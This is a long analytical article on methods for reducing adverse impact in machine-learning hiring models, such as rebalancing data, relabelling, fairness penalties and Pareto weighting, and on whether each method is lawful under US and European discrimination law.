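| Predictors | Training data | Accuracy | Black/white ratio | Hispanic/white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Unchanged | 60.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Questionnaire | Balanced | 58.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Interview | Unchanged | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
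| Interview | Balanced | 69.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both | Unchanged | 70.6% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Both | Balanced | 69.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every ratio improved, but none reached 0.8. The researchers then trained models on data in which Black and Hispanic applicants passed 1.4 times as often as white applicants. For the best model with both sets of predictors, the ratio for all non-white applicants rose by 0.10, to about 0.79, and accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Making the groups the same size added only about 0.01 to the ratios, and synthetic records worked about as well as real ones.

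Accuracy here means agreement with the company's past screening decisions. If those decisions were biased, a model that agrees with them less often may be better, but the data contain no measure of job performance to test this. The sample also came from a single employer. The researchers expected oversampling to have less effect on more accurate models, and the table is consistent with this, since the weak questionnaire model improved the most.

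The paper concludes that the loss of accuracy limits the practical value of oversampling. It later became part of a longer article combining three investigations, *Reducing Subgroup Differences in Personnel Selection through the Application of Machine Learning* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2023), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues doubt that machine learning can solve adverse impact. Yet the 2024 review by Hickman and colleagues cites that article when it recommends oversampling for having "only small effects on model accuracy", although Hickman was also the lead author of the oversampling paper.

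The review's recommendation and the 2023 judgement rest on the same experiment, so they are not independent findings. They differ because the researchers were answering different questions. In 2023 they tested whether oversampling could remove adverse impact, and it barely reduced it. The review compared oversampling with other mitigation methods, many of them unlawful in hiring. Oversampling compares well because it needs no new data, works with any type of model and reduces accuracy only slightly. An employer can reasonably use it, but should not expect it to raise an adverse impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. The review also cites work in which balancing the data and then adding a fairness penalty during training worked better than either step alone.

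### Is balancing lawful?

In the US, balancing is probably lawful, though no court has yet ruled on resampled training data. Hickman and colleagues call it lawful without reservation, since the model never uses a new applicant's race or sex and the developer finishes the work before anyone applies. In a 2023 document, the EEOC encouraged employers to reduce adverse impact while developing a tool, but it took the document off its website in January 2025. The supplement to the 2023 oversampling paper cites *Ricci* as establishing that employers may make a test fairer at the design stage. This overstates the ruling, since the Court commented on test design in a case about discarded results.

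An employer that collects more records from an under-represented group can say that it wanted accurate predictions for everyone. Reweighing records until pass rates match is harder to defend, because the employer has more trouble denying that it wanted a particular racial result.

European law does not require equal numbers from each group in the training data either, but the EU will soon regulate the data's quality. Hickman and colleagues knew of no law anywhere on the characteristics of training data. The AI Act, adopted the same year, requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and "sufficiently representative" data, and this duty will apply to hiring systems from December 2027. This duty gives developers a good reason to collect or oversample records from groups that the data barely cover.

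Giving more weight to a small group in the training data is also easy to reconcile with EU equality law, since it need not leave anyone else worse off. Weerts and colleagues draw on the US legal scholar Pauline Kim, who describes such strategies as removing bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair.

Balancing outcomes is less clearly lawful in Europe, because Poe's objection applies unless the interviewers really underrated group B. However, the oversampling experiment weakens his comparison with quotas, since even training data that favoured minority applicants did not produce equal selection. A European employer that wants to balance by ethnicity must also show under data protection law that it strictly needs the applicants' ethnic data. This requirement does not apply to data on sex.

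### Leaving out and dropping predictors

Leaving out the protected characteristic is the simplest change to the predictors, and US and European law all but require it. Other predictors may still act as proxies for the characteristic. A developer can check for this by training a second model to predict each applicant's group from the remaining predictors. If its predictions are accurate, the assessment model could reproduce the gap between groups.

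The next step is to drop the predictors with the largest group differences. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that leading vendors did this. Of the 322 companies they considered, 19 sold algorithmic assessments and published enough to study. On their websites in April 2019, sixteen of these vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed compliance or adverse impact in their own products, and three named the four-fifths rule.

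HireVue and Pymetrics gave the most detail. They built a model and tested it for adverse impact. If they found any, they removed or gave less weight to the predictors most closely correlated with group membership, then retested the model before any applicant used it. Both said this greatly reduced adverse impact and hardly affected accuracy. The researchers could not verify this because they had only the companies' public statements.

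The Brookings paper illustrates the method with a résumé model that gives points for playing lacrosse. People who played a team sport may work better in teams, but in the US lacrosse players tend to be affluent white men. If the developer removes the word "lacrosse", the model may rely instead on words like "sport" or "team", which apply to more people.

The cost depends on how much the dropped predictor says about the job. Suppose the model in the running example, with d = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, combines two predictors that are unrelated to each other within each group. One is a work sample, which has a correlation of 0.32 with performance and a group difference of 0.1. The other is years of unbroken employment, with a correlation of 0.24 and a group difference of 0.7. With the cut-off 0.5 above group A's mean, the results are:

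| Weight on unbroken employment | Correlation with performance | d | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Halving the predictor's weight barely lowers the model's correlation with performance, which makes the vendors' claim plausible. Dropping the predictor raises the impact ratio above 0.8 but lowers that correlation by a fifth. Without it, the model also ranks people less accurately within each group, as Raghavan and colleagues warn, because it ignores real differences between members of the same group as well as between groups.

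Real predictors are usually related. If unbroken employment is removed but a related predictor remains, such as total years of experience, the model gives that predictor more weight. The removal then reduces accuracy less and improves the ratio less. Weerts and colleagues mention a criminal justice dataset in which a few variables together fully captured the link between a protected characteristic and the outcome. Deleting the obvious proxies from such data would achieve little.

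In the US, dropping predictors is among the safer methods because employers have always chosen what to test, Title VII does not require them to use every valid predictor, and all applicants face the same rule. Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court challenge to such techniques when they wrote, and in 2024 Hickman and colleagues still found no case that settled whether developers may use group data this way. The employer's position is strongest if it can say that the predictor had little to do with the job. An applicant who loses points because the employer dropped a predictor for racial reasons could still allege disparate treatment.

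European law is at least as favourable. An employer that drops a weak predictor has one less criterion to justify if accused of indirect discrimination, and even Poe accepts removing neutral criteria that disadvantage a group.

### Transforming predictors by group

Instead of dropping a predictor, a developer can transform it until the groups look alike. In the disparate impact remover, which Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015, each person keeps their rank within their own group but receives the value that goes with that rank in a common distribution. For two groups, the common distribution lies midway between them:

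new value = average of A's and B's values at the person's within-group percentile

Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each group with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. An applicant from A who scores 60 is at the 50th percentile of A. The scores at that percentile are 60 in A and 50 in B, so the new score is their average, 55. An applicant from B who scores 60 is at the 84th percentile of B. The scores at that percentile are 70 in A and 60 in B, so the new score is 65. Both applicants gave the same answers, but the method lowers the score of the applicant from A by five points and raises the other's by five.

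The developer cannot avoid this by transforming only the training data. The model would then learn from scores with no group difference, but new applicants would have untransformed scores, and group B's would again be ten points lower on average. Any weight the model put on the test would bring the gap back. To remove it, the employer has to transform each new applicant's score, which requires knowing the applicant's group.

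Transforming predictors differently for each group is disparate treatment in the US. If the predictor is a test score, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bans adjusting it by group. Hickman and colleagues report that group-specific transformations can reduce bias without much loss of validity, but they consider them illegal for hiring in both the US and Europe. The method also fails to meet the European conditions for positive action because it changes everyone's score automatically, although an adjustment in favour of disabled applicants could be lawful in the UK.

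Learned fair representations, introduced by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 2013, are harder to classify. An encoder algorithm rewrites each person's predictors as a new set of numbers, meant to keep as much useful information as possible while hiding the person's group. The developer trains it with a combination of three penalties: for losing information about the person, for predicting the outcome badly, and for letting the groups differ.

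Hickman and colleagues class this method, like the disparate impact remover, as group-specific. Raghavan and colleagues describe encoders that use group data only while the developer builds them, and then process every applicant the same way. Both kinds exist, so whether the method is lawful depends on which kind the employer uses. If the encoder needs a new applicant's race or sex, an employer should not use it in the US or Europe. If it does not, it is legally closer to dropping predictors, which Raghavan and colleagues regard as a crude version of the same idea. But an employer may find it hard to explain to a court how the encoder's numbers relate to the job, while the reason for dropping a predictor such as lacrosse is easy to understand.

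### Changing the labels

Some developers alter the recorded outcomes themselves, a method that computer scientists call massaging. Kamiran and Calders first train an ordinary model on the data and use it to rank everyone. They then change the failures in group B that rank closest to passing into passes, and the passes in group A that rank closest to failing into failures. They make the same number of changes in each group, so the total number of passes stays the same:

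changes per group = (pass rate of A − pass rate of B) × number in A × number in B / total

For the 100 records, massaging changes (0.50 − 0.25) × 60 × 40 / 100 = 6 outcomes in each group. Group A drops from 30 passes to 24 and group B rises from 10 to 16, so both pass at 40%, as they did after reweighing. Unlike reweighing, which leaves every recorded outcome alone, massaging replaces 12 of them with outcomes that did not happen.

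Massaging also depends on a doubtful guess about which candidates the interviewers misjudged. If interviewers were biased against group B, they may have failed some excellent candidates and some average ones. The provisional model was trained on the same interviewers' decisions, so its ranking may carry the same bias. The six people it ranks closest to passing may therefore not be the ones who deserved to pass.

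In the US, massaging is riskier than reweighing, even though the finished model scores all applicants by the same rule. The 1991 ban makes it unlawful to "alter the results of" employment tests by race or sex in connection with selection. If the labels are old test scores, a rejected applicant could argue that massaging does this. The employer could reply that it changed no applicant's own result. No court has decided the point. The employer would also have trouble proving the model valid, because it trained the model on outcomes it knew to be false. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court rejected a validation study even though nobody had altered the rankings it was based on.

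Massaging is legally doubtful in Europe unless the employer has good evidence that the original labels were biased. Without that evidence, the developer has lowered some people's results and raised others' because of their group, which is the hidden preference that Poe describes. Even with it, the developer could overcorrect.

Choosing a different label for everyone avoids most of these problems. In 2019, researchers found that a US healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The remedy was to predict health instead. Similarly, a company whose managers give lower ratings to group B could train its model on sales or error rates, after checking that employees in B do get lower ratings than others with the same sales.

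An employer usually knows how the applicants it hired performed, but not how those it rejected would have done, and choosing a different label does not supply those outcomes. Weerts and colleagues suggest active learning, in which the developer seeks out data on the cases that would improve the model most. In hiring, this could mean interviewing some applicants whose scores from the current model are uncertain, whatever their group.

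Both changes are very likely lawful in the US and Europe. The employer can justify them as a better way to measure or predict performance, and that reason would hold even if the gap between the groups stayed the same.

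## Is it lawful to train a model for smaller group differences?

A developer can also keep the training data as it is and change the training objective. Ordinary training only minimises prediction error, whereas multi-objective optimisation looks for weights that give both accurate predictions and a small gap between groups.

Most versions of this method use group data only during training. The finished model doesn't use group membership to score applicants, so it is probably lawful in the US. In Europe, lawfulness depends largely on how far the developer narrows the gap between groups and whether the ground truth is biased. Some developers train a separate model for each group or use group membership as a predictor, which US law very likely forbids in hiring.

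### Adding the gap to the loss function

Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, started from ridge regression, a common way of predicting an outcome from many predictors. They added a third term to its loss function:

loss = Σ (actual outcome − predicted outcome)² + α × Σ (weight)² + β × Σ (group's mean score − overall mean score)²

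The first sum runs over people and measures prediction error. The second runs over predictors and discourages large weights, which often reflect chance patterns in the training data. The third runs over groups and grows as their mean scores differ more. It can cover sex, ethnicity and age at the same time. The developer chooses α and β, and β = 0 gives ordinary ridge regression.

The earlier résumé model, which combines a work sample with years of unbroken employment, shows what the penalty does. Unbroken employment has by far the larger group difference. If α is zero and the cut-off is 0.5 above group A's mean, the results are:

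| Penalty | Weight on work sample | Weight on unbroken employment | Correlation with performance | d | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Light | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Extreme | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the strong penalty, the cut-off is 0.65 standard deviations above group B's mean instead of 1.0. The share of B that passes rises from 15.9% to 25.8%, or from 63 people to 103, while 30.9% of A still pass. If the employer has only 248 places, it must raise the cut-off. It then selects about 160 people from A and 88 from B, instead of 185 and 63, and the ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.82.

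In the last row, the model marks applicants down for unbroken employment, although unbroken employment predicts good performance. The negative weight cancels the small gap that remains in the work sample. It also lowers the scores of group B applicants with unbroken employment.

### Pareto weighting

Psychologists had already found a way to balance the two aims when an employer combines a handful of tests. *Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) describes a procedure that calculates a series of test weights, running from the most valid combination to the one with the least adverse impact. Each set of weights is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other weights would narrow the gap without lowering the quality of the people selected. Each row of the table above is also Pareto-optimal. The employer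 picks a point in the series, since the method doesn't determine which one is right. An employer might readily accept the light penalty, which lowers the correlation by 0.01, but hesitate over the strong one, which lowers it by 0.06.

In earlier demonstrations, Pareto weights sometimes more than doubled the number of job offers to minority applicants, compared with weighting every test equally, but those figures came from the same data used to set the weights. Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity shrinkage*, used simulations to see how much of the gain remains with new applicants. When the tests mixed cognitive ability with other traits such as personality, much of the gain disappeared in samples of 500 or fewer. When all the tests measured specific cognitive abilities, the loss was usually negligible in samples of 100 or more. Pareto weights still typically did better than equal weights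 in samples of at least 100.

Hickman and colleagues conclude from this work that narrowing the gap between two groups requires at least 300 people. That minimum looks low for an employer with a mixed set of tests, and each additional group raises the number needed. Until recently, Pareto weighting could handle only one minority group and one measure of performance. De Corte, Sackett and Lievens (2024) set out to remove that limit in *Designing Pareto-Optimal Selection Systems for Multiple Minority Subgroups and Multiple Criteria*.

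### HireVue's test of the penalty

Rottman and his co-authors all worked for the interview vendor HireVue. They used recorded video interviews from 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. The organisation hired 13,518 of them and later rated each on a single question about how good an instructor they seemed. This rating was the ground truth. Human raters had evaluated the interviews at the time, so no algorithm influenced who was hired.

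Software transcribed the answers to four questions and turned them into 16,285 predictors. Most recorded only whether the applicant had used a particular word, and the rest came from a language model that takes context into account. The researchers trained the models on 70% of the applicants, penalising gaps by sex, ethnicity and age together, and tested them on the other 30%.

The largest gap was between Black and white applicants. Black instructors had received ratings 0.44 standard deviations lower than white instructors, and the ordinary model's scores differed by 0.62. The table shows how the results changed as the penalty rose. The last column is the ratio that each gap would produce if scores followed a bell curve and 30.9% of white applicants passed.

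| β | Validity | Black–white gap | Gap between over-40s and under-40s | Black/white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

At β = 0.3, the model achieved the first third of the reduction in group differences, and its validity fell by 0.013, a drop small enough to be chance. At β = 3, the model would satisfy the four-fifths rule but lose about a tenth of its validity.

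The researchers also tried removing the predictors that contributed most to the gaps, 100 at a time. After 3,000 removals, the Black–white gap was 0.13, the same as at β = 3, but validity had fallen to 0.44. Removal drops a predictor entirely, whereas the penalty can shrink its weight slightly. After removal, the algorithm can also still improve its predictions by reproducing the gap from the remaining predictors. If men receive lower ratings, for instance, a phrase like "my husband" helps predict ratings because it identifies women.

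The study has weaknesses beyond its authors' commercial interest. It covers one employer and relies on a one-question rating. HireVue's software inferred each applicant's sex, ethnicity and age from their name and a still from the video, and got ethnicity right 87% of the time. The researchers expect that asking applicants for this information would have given better results.

A later paper, *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025), supports the main finding with simulations and tests of the penalty on six real assessments. The penalty kept validity similar to that of conventional scoring and lowered the risk of adverse impact. Pareto weighting did about as well in the simulations but became slow with many predictors. In samples below about 150, the penalty worked better when it was applied to individual test questions.

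### Adversarial debiasing and tuning

The penalty in the loss function acts only on group means. Adversarial debiasing can also remove other differences, such as a wider spread of scores in one group. It uses two neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple calculations:

1. The main network scores the people in the training data.
2. A second network, the adversary, receives each score and learns to predict the person's group from it.
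3. The developer's algorithm adjusts the main network to lower its own error and raise the adversary's.

The main network's loss is its prediction error minus λ times the adversary's error, and the steps repeat many times. If the two groups are equally large, an adversary could identify a person's group from the score about 60% of the time at d = 0.5 and 53% at d = 0.15. Once it does no better than chance, the scores contain no information about group membership. The developer then discards the adversary and uses only the main network to score new applicants.

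This method suits complex models, but there is less evidence for it in hiring. Hickman and colleagues found very few studies that narrowed group gaps while training a language model directly on an outcome. They suspect the difficulty of doing so explains why HireVue's researchers chose ridge regression.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as α or the number of layers in a neural network. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different hyperparameters and keep the most accurate. In fairness-aware hyperparameter tuning, they also measure each version's group gap and choose one that does well on both accuracy and the gap, without changing the loss function. Hickman and colleagues cite research in which this method improved diversity without reducing accuracy.

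HireVue's data suggest that choosing among ordinary models can reduce group differences only slightly. Researchers compared nine such models, built with three algorithms and three sets of predictors, and found Black–white gaps of 0.55 to 0.62. The model with the smallest gap had a validity of 0.520. The lightest penalty they tried, β = 0.1, gave a smaller gap of 0.53 and a higher validity of 0.553. Tuning can help an employer choose between similar models, but it will not remove a gap they all share.

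### The cost in predictive bias

Narrowing an unbiased model's score gap creates predictive bias, which is roughly the outcome gap minus validity times the score gap. With an outcome gap of 0.3 standard deviations and a validity of 0.5, a score gap of 0.6 gives no bias, but a score gap of 0.2 makes the model overrate the lower-scoring group by 0.2 standard deviations. In HireVue's data, the bias between Black and white instructors rose from 0.13 with no penalty on group differences to 0.42 with the heaviest penalty.

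Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, proved that a better algorithm cannot avoid the problem. They asked which score gives the best performance among the people selected while keeping the adverse impact ratio above a required level. The answer is:

best score = expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

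Both terms depend only on the applicant's predictors, and λ rises with the required ratio. The second term is zero only if the ordinary model already meets the requirement. Otherwise, if the predictors contain any information about group membership, the term raises minority applicants' scores more on average than other applicants' scores. This gives the scores predictive bias even if none of the predictors had it.

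Some minority applicants also lose out under the formula. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two applicants from group B both have an expected performance of 0.4. The first has predictors typical of B, which give a 70% probability of belonging to B, and scores 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75. The second has predictors more typical of A, which give a 20% probability of belonging to B, and scores 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.50. An applicant from A with the same predictors as the first would also score 0.75.

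In 4,320 simulated runs with five common kinds of test, Zhang and colleagues found statistically significant predictive bias in 90%. When they raised the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 in one set of simulations, validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37. At 0.7 and above, the constrained model selected more minority applicants overall but rejected more than 20% of those the ordinary model would have selected. Validity fell less in HireVue's data, probably because an algorithm with thousands of predictors has more ways to replace one that widens the gap between groups.

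All these results rest on the assumption that the recorded outcome is correct. If supervisors underrate group B, the measured "bias" is partly a correction for that. Rottman and colleagues accept that how their method should be used depends on the source of the outcome gap. Researchers can avoid this question by using data where the answer is known. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trains a résumé scorer on scores with a built-in gender bias, and the same dataset includes "blind" scores balanced between men and women. Equal selection rates are a sensible target there, but an employer has only one set of ratings, with no blind set to compare it to.

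### Separate models and group as a predictor

A single model can fit both groups badly if a predictor matters in one group but not in the other. Hickman and colleagues give the example of commitment to an employer, which may predict resignations less accurately among women than among men. A developer could train one model on men and another on women, each with its own weights. A simpler version uses one model with group membership as a predictor, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for everyone in a group.

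Research outside hiring has found that these methods can improve accuracy and reduce adverse impact at the same time, but they do not always narrow the gap. Adding race as a predictor adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each member of a group, to correct the single model's error for that group. HireVue's ordinary model slightly overrated Black instructors compared with their recorded ratings, so adding race would probably have lowered Black applicants' scores.

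The US law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that such models can be lawful. She thinks lawyers wrongly assume that discrimination law forbids every use of a racial classification. An algorithm might use race only to decide how much weight to give other facts, which she argues can make it more accurate and fairer. Hickman and colleagues "strongly disagree" because they regard separate models as disparate treatment or subgroup norming.

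Hickman and colleagues give little argument, but they are very likely right about hiring. Hellman was writing about algorithms in general, including those in fields with no equivalent of the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores. In hiring, two applicants with identical answers would get different scores because one is Black and the other white, and *Manhart* shows that greater accuracy would not excuse this. Arguing that each applicant received only one score, so none was altered, might get an employer around the 1991 ban but would not answer a claim of disparate treatment. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions, so a court is now less likely to accept Hellman's argument than when she made it.

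### Which variants an employer may use

| Variant | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning for accuracy and a small gap | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Pareto weights or a light penalty | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Penalty or adversary that makes groups' scores nearly equal | Uncertain | Doubtful unless the ground truth is biased |
| Separate models, or group as a predictor | Very likely unlawful | Doubtful |

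In the US, Hickman and colleagues class multi-objective optimisation as lawful test design, citing Rupp, Song and Strah's *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (2020), which examines whether Pareto weighting is legally defensible. No court has decided the question. Rottman and colleagues go further, saying that leaving group membership out of the predictors "ensures" that there is no disparate treatment. That is too confident, because lawyers dispute whether a racial motive can make a neutral formula unlawful, and the Office of Legal Counsel now says it can.

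An employer that accepts a slightly less valid model with a much smaller gap can argue that it chose a good test. But if it raises the penalty β until the ratio reaches exactly 0.8, it leaves a record that it was aiming for a racial result. It may also have to explain why the model penalises something useful on the job, as the extreme-penalty model does. Either way, the employer should settle the weights before anyone applies, because *Ricci* protects applicants' expectations once the process has begun.

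Age is an easier case under US federal law. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that it does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A penalty on the age gap therefore carries little federal risk when it helps workers aged 40 and over, but some states also protect younger workers.

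In Europe, a light penalty may strengthen an employer's defence to indirect discrimination. An employer would struggle to call HireVue's ordinary model "necessary" when a version with two-thirds of the Black–white gap was almost as valid. A heavy penalty is more vulnerable to Poe's objection that changing the loss function hides a preference inside the weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best score under a binding requirement includes a bonus for resembling the minority group, which supports him. His comparison with quotas is imperfect, because an applicant from A with the same answers gets the same bonus. But if the ratings are accurate, the bonus puts some weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones, as in *Abrahamsson*. If the employer can show that the ratings underrate a group, Weerts and colleagues' reply applies, and the penalty is lawful to the extent that it corrects the error.

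A European employer that trains a model with a penalty on gaps between ethnic groups must also meet the data protection conditions for using ethnicity data. These conditions do not apply to a penalty on the gap between men and women.

Separate models are likely to be direct discrimination in Europe, because the employer applies a different formula to each group. Weerts and colleagues describe a possible exception for a predictor that works in only one group, but it remains untested. UK law allows an employer to treat disabled applicants more favourably, so a British employer could train a separate model for them if it improved their chances.

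## Is race-conscious design of a race-blind model lawful in the US?

Rebalancing training data and adding a fairness penalty raise the same legal question in the US, because both use group data to build a model that scores every applicant by one rule. The model is lawful if disparate treatment only means applying different rules to different people, but it may be unlawful if the term also covers a neutral rule that the employer chose for a racial reason. Hickman and colleagues adopt the narrower meaning. They had no ruling on machine learning to rely on, but courts have ruled on a written exam and a school admissions policy that officials designed with race in mind.

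### Support for race-conscious design

The usual starting point is *Ricci*, where the Supreme Court said that an employer may design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009). The Court added that it was deciding only when an employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid a disparate impact, which suggests that designing a fair test is not intentional discrimination. But the Court did not need these remarks to decide the case, and adjusting weights until the groups' pass rates match is not obviously the same as giving each person a fair opportunity.

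In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already approved a process closer to machine learning. The Justice Department had sued Nassau County, New York, in 1977 for discriminating against Black, Latino and female applicants to its police force. The county settled, but its 1983 and 1987 entrance exams again had severe adverse impact, and in 1990 the two sides agreed to develop a new exam together. More than 25,000 applicants took it in 1994. A committee of experts from both sides then compared combinations of the exam's 25 sections for validity and adverse impact, and recommended counting nine sections. It rejected the combination with the least adverse impact because that combination was the least valid.

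Sixty-eight white and Latino applicants sued, arguing that they would have done better if the county had counted the cognitive sections. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal. The county had used the same scoring and cut-offs for everyone, so it had not classified anyone by race, and the 1991 ban on altering scores did not apply. The court also found no intent to discriminate. Under Supreme Court precedent, intent means acting because of the harm to a group, and the county had acted to reduce the harm to Black applicants. The judges warned that the opposite rule would discourage employers from correcting past discrimination.

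The committee did by hand much of what a fairness penalty does. It had the applicants' group data, and it gave 16 of 25 possible predictors a weight of zero based on both validity and the gap between groups. It even did this after the applicants had taken the test, whereas a developer normally fixes a model's weights before anyone applies.

*Hayden* has several weaknesses as a precedent for employers. It binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the county was acting under court orders after years of litigation. The judges also relied on the plaintiffs still scoring higher than Black applicants on average, reasoning that two Supreme Court justices have since attacked. The plaintiffs also argued that race was a motivating factor, which is enough to establish a violation under section 703(m) of Title VII. The court never really answered this argument, because it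 said the suit contained no Title VII claims, although it had just decided one.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* narrowed *Hayden* further. When the Second Circuit refused to rehear the firefighters' case in 2008, one judge cited *Hayden* as authority for neutral but race-conscious steps to avoid liability. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment a year later, so *Hayden* no longer protects an employer that throws out results, though it may still protect one that changes its test for the future. In 2013 the Second Circuit rejected a white police captain's challenge to a new promotion exam in Buffalo. The court distinguished *Ricci* because the captain objected to a general overhaul of the promotion rules, while New Haven had discarded particular results because of who had passed.

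The EEOC gave similar advice in May 2023, in a document on the adverse impact of software and algorithms. It said that an employer that discovers adverse impact while developing a tool can take steps to reduce the impact or choose a different tool. The document was nonbinding technical assistance, which probably does not count as the formal interpretation an employer needs for immunity under section 713(b). An employer that relied on it before the EEOC took it down in January 2025 still has some evidence of good faith.

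Two legal scholars conclude, for different reasons, that race-conscious design can be lawful. Pauline Kim, in articles published from 2017 onwards, argues that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from auditing an algorithm and revising it for future applicants. In her view, many race-aware steps in building a model are not disparate treatment and need no special justification. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2019), treats such steps as a kind of affirmative action and argues that the law leaves room for it. Bent's argument has become riskier to rely on since the EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines and the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. These changes affect Kim's argument less because it does not depend on an exception for affirmative action.

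*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) argues that discarding New Haven's exam results created visible victims, whereas nobody can study for a résumé screener, which is used before any decision to hire or promote. It also compares adjusting an algorithm during training to the New Haven consultants' oversampling of minority firefighters, to which the Supreme Court did not object.

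The timing argument is sound on expectations, but the point about victims is weaker for software than for paper exams. If the employer keeps the unmitigated model, a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for both versions, run the application through each and find out whether the applicant would have gotten the interview without the change. Salem and colleagues also assume that the employer has first found strong evidence of a barrier in its hiring process. They rely on *Johnson* for the more ambitious designs, in which group membership can affect how the employer compares applicants.

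### The Justice Department's argument from motive

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view in its June 2026 opinion. It says that a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group who are "balanced down". On this view, even if the finished model ignores race, its legality would depend on why the developer chose its weights.

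*Ricci* is the best support for this argument. The trial court had found no discrimination because every candidate took the same test and New Haven promoted nobody. The Supreme Court disagreed and warned against letting employers discard test results "or other employment practices" to obtain a preferred racial balance. Treating candidates identically on the surface is therefore not a complete defence. But New Haven already knew the race of the people who would lose their promotions, whereas a developer who sets weights before anyone applies does not.

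The office also cites the Second Circuit's *United States v. Brennan* (2011), which extended *Ricci* to sex discrimination. New York City's school board had settled a federal lawsuit over its custodian exams by giving permanent jobs and seniority to particular minority and female custodians, and white male colleagues sued. The court held that the board could not defend these awards as affirmative action, because *Weber* and *Johnson* cover, at most, forward-looking plans that benefit every member of a group. It held that an employer giving benefits to individuals needs *Ricci*'s strong basis in evidence, and sent the case back to decide whether the board had one. *Brennan* has little bearing on a neutral model, because the board had picked the beneficiaries by race and sex. It matters more if a court decides that race-conscious design is disparate treatment, because it limits the employer's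 ability to fall back on an affirmative-action defence.

The newest authority is *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding constitutional test, and struck down a Louisiana map that added a second congressional district with a Black majority. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* reports Justice Alito's reasoning that the state's "underlying goal was racial". The Office of Legal Counsel quotes his statement that strict scrutiny applies "if race played a role in a decision made by a government actor". Read literally, that statement would cover a city that trains a model with a penalty on the Black–white gap.

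The comparison with a voting map is only partly convincing. A legislature that wants a Black-majority district moves particular voters into it because of their race, while a penalty changes the weight on a predictor for everyone. The comparison is stronger when the developer has a numerical target, since raising the penalty until the adverse impact ratio reaches 0.8 is a little like moving a boundary until the district is more than half Black.

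The office's argument also fits badly with Title VII. Under section 703(k), an employer breaks the law if it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, and the office accepts that such claims exist. An employer that adopts the alternative to comply changes a neutral practice because of its racial results. If that were always discrimination, the employer would break the law whichever model it chose. The majority in *Ricci* tried to give effect to both the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions, and it rejected the firefighters' argument that avoiding disparate impact can never justify race-conscious action.

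### *Coalition for TJ*

The office also cites a dissent about school admissions. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, Alito (2024) objected when the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling on Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school in Virginia. Until 2020 the school relied heavily on standardised tests, and Asian American students received 65% to 75% of its offers. Its principal then told students that the school did not reflect the racial composition of the county's schools, and a board member demanded explicit action on the under-representation of Black and Hispanic students.

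The board dropped the tests. It now allocates about 450 of the 550 places among middle schools in proportion to their size and fills the rest using grades, essays and factors such as low family income. The policy does not mention race. In its first year, the Black share of offers rose from under 3% to 7.9% and the Hispanic share from 3.3% to 11.3%, while the Asian American share fell to 54.4%. The school made 64 more offers than the year before, but 56 fewer to Asian Americans.

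A trial judge blocked the policy after finding that the board had acted partly to change the school's racial make-up. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, reversed by two votes to one in 2023. According to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*, Asian Americans made up slightly less than half of the applicants but received more than half of the offers. The majority therefore found no disparate impact on them and rejected the claim.

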